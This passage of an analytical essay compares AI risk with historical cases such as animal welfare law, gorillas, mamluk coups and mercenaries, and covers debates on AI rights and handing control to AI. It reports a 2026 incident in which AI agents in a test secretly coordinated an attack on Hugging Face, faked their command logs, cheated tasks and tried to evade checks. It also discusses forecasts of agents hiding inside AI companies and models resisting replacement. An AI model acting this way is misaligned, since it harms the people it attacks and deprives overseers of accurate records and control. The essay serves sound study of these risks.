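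Both sides seem to be partly right. A deal requires communication, but people also have to prefer bargaining to the alternatives. They bargain with honeyguides because nobody has bred a tame one and finding bees without them is slow. A bargain may also be worth very little to the weaker party. Grace suggested offering ants their lives, and perhaps a plate of honey, if they leave the house. If poison costs $4 and the homeowner doesn't care about ants, he will pay them at most $4 to leave. The ants would still be better off with that deal than with the poison.

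### Protection by law

People can also decide to protect animals that have nothing to bargain with. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly, and many countries later passed broader laws. These laws often leave out the animals that people use most. The US Animal Welfare Act doesn't cover animals on ordinary food farms, and federal regulators don't apply the law on humane slaughter to poultry, although Americans eat more than nine billion chickens a year.

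A farmer who gives hens more room has higher costs than his neighbours and may go out of business. Welfare laws can solve this problem by requiring his competitors to do the same. When the European Union banned bare battery cages from 2012, the rule applied to every egg producer in the union but not to farmers elsewhere, so imports could still undercut EU producers.

In 2021 a team at the London School of Economics reviewed the evidence that octopuses, crabs and their relatives can feel, and found at least a realistic possibility that they do. The next year Britain included them in a law that requires an official committee to consider how government policy affects sentient animals but doesn't ban boiling lobsters alive.

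Most legal systems treat animals as property, so animals can't hold rights of their own. Sebo's *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future of Legal Personhood* describes two attempts to change this in New York. In 2018 the state's highest court declined to hear a case on behalf of two captive chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy, though one judge wrote in support of its merits. In 2022 the court ruled against releasing an elephant named Happy from the Bronx Zoo, with two judges dissenting. Colorado's supreme court rejected a similar claim for five elephants in January 2025. Courts elsewhere have sometimes gone further. In 2016 an Argentine judge ordered a zoo to send a chimpanzee named Cecilia to a sanctuary.

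The New York judges worried about how far such a right would extend, given how many animals people keep and kill. Sebo accepts that the argument extends to many other beings and thinks people should follow it. He argues that if there is a realistic chance that insects can suffer, the law should give them at least some protection for their own sake, and that the same goes for some future AI systems. There are roughly 120 million insects for every person, so he doesn't expect them to get the same legal treatment as people.

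The Canadian philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed a more detailed scheme in *Zoopolis* (2011). They based animals' political rights on how the animals live with people, as well as on what they can feel.

| Animals | Political status | What people would owe them |
|---|---|---|
| Domesticated, such as dogs and cows | Citizens | Membership of society, medical care, and a say through people who know them |
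| Wild but living among people, such as pigeons and urban foxes | Residents | Safety from persecution, but not full care |
| Wild and living apart | Sovereign communities | Their territory, and freedom from being ruled |

Donaldson and Kymlicka argued that because people brought domestic animals into society and made them dependent, people can't now treat these animals as outsiders. Some other defenders of animal rights, notably Gary Francione, want people to stop breeding domestic animals, because a dependent animal is always at its owner's mercy. Donaldson and Kymlicka answered that dependence is not degrading in itself. People with severe intellectual disabilities also rely on others to interpret what they want, and they are still citizens.

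The part about wild animals has drawn the most criticism. Oscar Horta objected that sovereignty suits communities that can look after their members, while in most wild species nearly all the young starve or are eaten soon after birth. Leaving those animals alone might respect their independence without doing them much good. No country has adopted the scheme. Animals could not enforce it themselves, so like every law that protects animals, it would depend on some people being willing to restrain others.

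### Gorillas, dogs and AI

Such people have helped mountain gorillas recover. In the early 1980s about 250 were left in the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo. Surveys there in 2015–16 counted 604, and a 2018 survey of the other population, around Bwindi in Uganda, counted 459, for a total of 1,063. Guards follow many of the groups every day, and vets treat injured animals in the forest. Martha Robbins and colleagues found that groups under this daily care had grown by about 4% a year over several decades, while other Virunga groups had slowly shrunk.

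Tourists now pay up to $1,500 each to spend an hour with mountain gorillas, so the animals are useful to people as well as loved. Grauer's gorillas, their close relatives in eastern Congo, attract far fewer visitors and have lost more than half their population since the 1990s. War and mining in their forests explain much of the decline. The two kinds of gorilla are about equally intelligent, and the difference in their fortunes came almost entirely from what people did.

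In *Human Compatible* (2019), the AI researcher Stuart Russell used gorillas to illustrate a danger from AI. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and gorillas now have no future except the one that people allow them. Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether people can avoid the gorillas' position and keep control of their own lives after making machines much more intelligent than themselves. The recovery of mountain gorillas makes the comparison less bleak but doesn't answer his question, because the gorillas had no part in the decision to save them.

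In a 2026 book review, which Mint carried, The Economist compared AI with dogs. Dogs are better than people at smelling game and hearing enemies at night, but people are in charge. The hopeful case is that AI will likewise add to what people can do and stay obedient. The obvious weakness of the comparison, as the review noted, is that AI may improve much faster than any breeder could improve a dog, and may do so by itself. A dog's advantages are also confined to a few senses, and it can't use simple tools or plan a way out of its position.

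The review also mentions a theory that dogs helped modern humans outcompete the Neanderthals, and uses it to explain why neither America nor China wants to be second to build a superintelligent ally. The theory is shaky, since the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago and the oldest confirmed dogs are less than half that age. Wolves may have started to become dogs much earlier, but nobody has found confirmed remains of these transitional animals.

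According to the review, Elon Musk has said that people may end up like "pet labradors" to superintelligent robots. Labradors get food, affection and medical care, which is more than most animals get from people. But they don't decide whether to breed, and about a quarter carry a genetic deletion that appears to make them unusually hungry. The deletion is even more common among assistance labradors, perhaps because a hungry dog is easier to train.

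## Judging whether a precedent applies to AI

People have compared AI with labradors, gorillas, slave soldiers and conquistadors, which lead to very different expectations. Labradors mostly do as they are told, while Egypt's slave soldiers killed their sultan. AI resembles each of them in some way, but almost any two things have something in common. A precedent's relevance depends on whether what caused the historical outcome is also present in the case of AI.

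### How to test a comparison

Judging whether a precedent applies to AI starts with the causes of the historical outcome. "Soldiers who could talk in private killed a ruler who was about to dismiss them, and nobody was strong enough to stop them" gives causes that someone could look for in other cases, unlike the moral "powerful servants turn on their masters."

The next step is to list the conditions those causes needed and check whether each holds for a particular kind of AI at a particular date, because the answer may change as AI improves. Other cases can then be used to test the list. A case where the same conditions held but things turned out differently suggests that the list is missing something. A case with the same outcome but without one of the conditions suggests that the condition wasn't necessary. Deciding beforehand what would count against the comparison also helps, because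 otherwise people will stretch it to fit whatever happens.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker, quoted in Scott Alexander's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* (2026), compares AI safety to aviation safety. Nobody has a grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. Engineers learn that metal fatigue caused one crash, start inspecting for it, and move on to the next problem. Decker expects AI to become safe in the same way. This approach works for aeroplanes because a crash doesn't end aviation and investigators can usually find out what happened.

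An incident in July 2026 met the first condition and most of the second. OpenAI had given a test of hacking skill to tens of thousands of AI agents, which can work on a task by themselves for days. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed much of the incident for the evaluation group METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. But in about 7% of the records they examined, an agent had run one command and made it look as if it had run another. Decker's comparison is weakest here, because an aeroplane doesn't tamper with its own flight recorder.

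Alexander answered Decker with a different comparison. In it, Decker falls into Hell, where demons who are stronger than he is but extremely slow enslave him. They beat him for mistakes and escape attempts until he stops making either. Then they decide to create millions of copies of him and his friends, all stronger than demons. The demons would be foolish to expect obedience, because the beatings have changed Decker's behavior but not his desires.

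The story depends on Decker having wanted his freedom before the demons caught him. An AI system has no earlier life and gets whatever aims it has from training. People disagree about whether training will produce aims that the designers don't want, and the story can't settle that.

### The coup of 1250, condition by condition

The Egyptian coup of 1250 is a better case for a full test because it happened and its causes are fairly clear. The mamluks of the Bahriyya regiment shared an identity and could talk in private. They were the strongest force near a new sultan, Turanshah, who had reportedly threatened their officers.

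Their shared identity came from having had the same master and barracks. Many of the July agents were copies of the same model, which is a closer tie. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tended to help others they regarded as peers, even to their own disadvantage. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing the test but would give the others useful information. Others pressed agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets to volunteer. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

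Common interest may explain much of this solidarity, however. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they could all gain from finding a way to cheat. The solidarity was also incomplete. A copy of the METR report on the forum LessWrong mentions an agent that judged another agent's activity to be malicious and refused to take part.

Bad behaviour also spread by example. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the ideas agents shared on their message board were ways to cheat. After one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another showed that it worked, hundreds dropped other projects to join in. Agents that first reached the board during the attack joined the attack very quickly, and most of them had no part in planning it.

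The July agents also had the second condition, private communication, for several days. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a system meant for installing software. Unlike conversations in a barracks, most of these messages survived, and investigators could read them along with much of the agents' written reasoning. There was so much material that the investigators had to leave a lot of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

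The agents' nearest equivalent to the mamluks' control of force would have been control of the machines they ran on, which they did not have. Early on 12 July a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspected that an outside process had ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

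This condition could change as AI improves. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models pursuing the wrong aims had been low in July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, says METR questioned Anthropic's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

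Ajeya Cotra, one of the July investigators, expects the protection provided by agents' limited capability to disappear quickly. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that within six months agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. They might then bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect them. This is her personal judgement, but she had read the evidence more closely than almost anyone outside OpenAI.

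The July incident involved no succession crisis. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with a much larger budget, but nobody doubted who ran OpenAI.

The last condition, a threat to the group's position, fits worst. The mamluks killed Turanshah to protect themselves, whereas the agents were trying to pass a test, and some were willing to wreck their own runs to help others pass. They worked hard to get around a check on how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had never switched that check on. The incident therefore shows that agents can conspire, but not that they would do so to avoid replacement.

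### Similar soldiers, different outcomes

Other corps shared an identity and could talk in private, but did not always act like the Bahriyya.

| Case | New ruler? | Threat to the soldiers? | Strong enough to win? | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samarra, 861 | No | Yes | Yes | Killed the caliph |
| Rome, 193, facing Severus | Yes | Yes | No | Gave up without a fight |
| Damascus, after 1193 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Left to serve the ruler's brother |
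| Egypt, November 1249 | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Waited for the heir |
| Egypt, May 1250 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Killed the sultan |

The Samarra case suggests that a succession crisis isn't necessary, and the Roman case suggests that being able to win matters a great deal. The mamluks' patience in 1249 could be due either to the lack of a threat or to the French army invading Egypt.

Damascus is an exception. When Saladin died in 1193, his son al-Afdal inherited the city and pushed out many of his father's commanders. They went to Cairo, where another son, al-Aziz, was sultan, and encouraged him to turn on his brother, who lost Damascus in 1196. Al-Afdal survived, perhaps because the men he had dismissed had somewhere else to go. In November 2025, Anthropic took a small step toward giving replaced AI models a similar alternative. It promised to preserve its publicly released models after retiring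 them, partly because models might otherwise misbehave to avoid being replaced.

These cases are famous, so they can help identify which conditions matter but not how often such soldiers rebelled. For AI, the comparison with 1250 would look weaker if agents facing replacement regularly reported one another's plots in tests they could not distinguish from real work. It would look stronger if agents resisted replacement even when resisting did not help them complete their assigned task.

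### Differences that cut both ways

A sultan could not copy his most loyal mamluk, but an AI company can test one model thoroughly and then run a million copies. However, the copies share any hidden fault. Suppose a ruler hires 100 guards, each with a 5% chance of being disloyal. If their loyalties are independent, about five will be disloyal, and the rest can stop them. If the guards are copies of one another, there is a 95% chance that all are loyal and a 5% chance that none are.

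Training and testing also give developers more control than any ruler had. Al-Salih could not return a mamluk to boyhood and raise him differently, or stage his own death a thousand times to see what his soldiers would do. Developers can retrain a model, run it through the same simulated situation many times, and partly inspect what happens inside it. But a model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested, and the July agents spent much of their effort working out how OpenAI would score them.

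The machines mostly have the advantage in speed. More than fifty agents were using the main message board within hours of its first message, and the attack on Hugging Face was under way three days later. People who review a system once a week would have missed all of it.

The biggest difference between these precedents and AI may be the size of the gap in intelligence. Cortés was no cleverer than the leaders of Tlaxcala, and Turanshah's killers were not clearly cleverer than Turanshah. Weaker parties often survived by recognizing the danger and joining forces against it, which may be impossible against something that can predict whatever they try. History offers little evidence about gaps that large, except perhaps in how people treat animals, and that comparison is imperfect because, as Grace pointed out, ants can't talk to people.

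The conquistadors Kokotajlo describes also relied on local allies, and the mamluks relied on Egyptian peasants for grain. AI still depends on people to build chips and run power stations, but robots might eventually do that work, which would leave people with much less to bargain with.

Independence could also reduce conflict. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, argued that a very capable AI might find most of what it needed elsewhere in the solar system and would have little reason to fight eight billion people over one planet. It might also value life on Earth as a unique store of information. This is a fair objection to the view that extermination is inevitable. But an AI that could eventually leave might still want the Earth's land and energy first, and it could let humanity decline without hostility, as people did with horses when they stopped breeding them.

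### Thirteen risks, chosen by outcome

*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, written with extensive help from AI, skips most of these checks. Its section on hired power lists ten cases, from the Praetorian Guard to Microsoft's dealings with IBM, and the employer fares badly in all of them.

Some hired outsiders were loyal even when it cost them their lives. In 1527 most of the pope's Swiss Guards died holding off an invading army while he escaped, and in 1792 hundreds of Swiss soldiers died at the palace of Louis XVI. Switzerland's cantons supplied troops under long-term contracts and wanted to keep their customers, which may be why rulers could trust the soldiers. A reader who sees only betrayals would miss this possible reason for loyalty.

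The essay's cases also differ more than its heading, "Do Not Trust Your Mercenaries", suggests. The Byzantine emperor Andronikos II hired the Catalan Company to fight the Turks, and the Catalans mistreated his subjects. But they devastated Thrace only after the court had their leader murdered, so the case is partly about the danger of threatening armed men. In 1802 Napoleon sent Polish soldiers to Haiti to put down a slave rebellion, and some of them joined the rebels. Their disobedience was bad for Napoleon, but it helped people fighting slavery, which makes it an odd example of something going wrong.

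The essay suggests that cutting the janissaries off from outside loyalties only tied them more closely to their own corps. But the corps became hardest to control after the rules enforcing that separation had weakened and its members had families and shops. The danger may therefore lie in strict separation or in relaxing it. Anyone designing AI safeguards would need to know which, and they can't learn that from a list of disasters.

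### Should AI have rights?

Some people want to change the relationship with AI before it becomes dangerous. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, starts from a commitment problem: people and an AI with different goals can't reliably promise to leave each other alone. People have a reason to switch the AI off or retrain it. Knowing this, the AI has a reason to resist, which gives people more reason to act first.

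Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm. Humans and AI systems could then profit from many small exchanges, and either side would lose that income by attacking the other. Salib and Goldstein think a right to kind treatment would not be enough, because it would burden people and give them little reason to keep their word.

Giving an AI the right to keep some of what it earns protects people only if the AI expects that right to last. Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack is worth 60 to the AI. If people take everything it earns, peace is worth nothing to it, so it attacks. If it can keep 10 a year, and each year there is a 90% chance that the arrangement will last another year, peace is worth 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100, and the AI does better by trading. If the chance falls to 80%, peace is worth only 50, so it attacks.

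Salib and Goldstein's proposal fits several of the historical cases. Muslim merchants were safer in Indian ports where their neighbours profited from them, and a Roman slave's fund was worth less to him because his owner could take it back. The main warning is what happened to horses. If machines can eventually do everything more cheaply than people, trading with people will be worth very little to them, while an attack may become easier. Property rights would also let AI systems save up resources, which is how Christiano feared they might gain influence. The proposal therefore looks most promising while AI and people still need each other.

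In *Alignment Cuts Both Ways*, Degroot (2026) argues that people may have moral responsibilities to intelligent machines, and that exploiting such capable systems has disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism. On this view, AI alignment should help machines understand what they are instead of enslaving them.

Colonial history is a good reason to take this seriously. Colonisers often denied the abilities of people whose land or labour they wanted, so those who profit from a being's work are poor judges of what it is owed. The comparison is weaker on other points. Colonised people could obviously suffer, and had homes and plans of their own before the colonisers came. Nobody knows whether an AI system can suffer, and its makers may have shaped whatever it wants. Degroot's argument is a reason to investigate and avoid needless cruelty, but it doesn't show that loosening control over an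 untested system would be safe.

### The dispute over handing over control

Others would go further and let AI govern. In *Against Against Handover* (2026), Scott Alexander distinguishes this from wanting AI to replace people. He thinks of the state as a service provider, and argues that people would be better off letting well-designed machines govern if they could provide order and settle disputes better than politicians do.

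Alexander's best argument is about soldiers. Like Freestone, Alexander expects rulers to need people less once machines replace soldiers and workers, many of whom believe in democracy. Whoever commands the machines can then stage a coup, whether that is the president alone or three officials who must agree. Alexander therefore suggests building military AI that is loyal to democracy and would refuse such orders. Further proposals include an AI president and a parliament of AI representatives, each trained to vote as one citizen would with more time and knowledge.

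In *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a slower route to a similar outcome, which they consider the least bad plan they know of. The United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public, and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the Japanese technology site ITmedia, control of infrastructure and the military then passes to AI, provided its safety is assured. The plan is appealing because it allows years for testing and stops one company or country from controlling the only superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, which published it, admits that predicting the plan's effects is like planning for a third world war, but with even less help from past cases.

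In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that most people have never agreed to give an AI control. They might live comfortably, but they would no longer choose their civilisation's direction, and Teslo doesn't see what democracy would mean there. It is also unclear how anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent before giving it control. Richard of Gloucester, for example, had seemed a loyal brother to Edward IV until he became protector.

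Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also rejects government by AI. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Amodei says that people have defended autocracy since ancient times as faster or wiser. He argues that even if they were right, self-government would be worth more than efficiency, and that the same applies to AI. This argument doesn't depend on AI being dangerous, so better safety tests would not refute it.

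Mowshowitz replies that opponents of handover have no workable alternative. The researcher Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in charge by using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI. Barak himself says this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and nobody has a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every real alternative to handover is worse, except not building superintelligence.

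The test applied to the coup of 1250 also applies to Alexander's comparison with soldiers. Soldiers in long-established democracies rarely help a president seize power. If that is because they believe in democracy, machines with the same belief might be just as reluctant. But soldiers also have families among the citizens, expect a trial if the coup fails, and can't be sure that other units will join them. Copies of a single model would have no families and could be much surer that the other copies would join.
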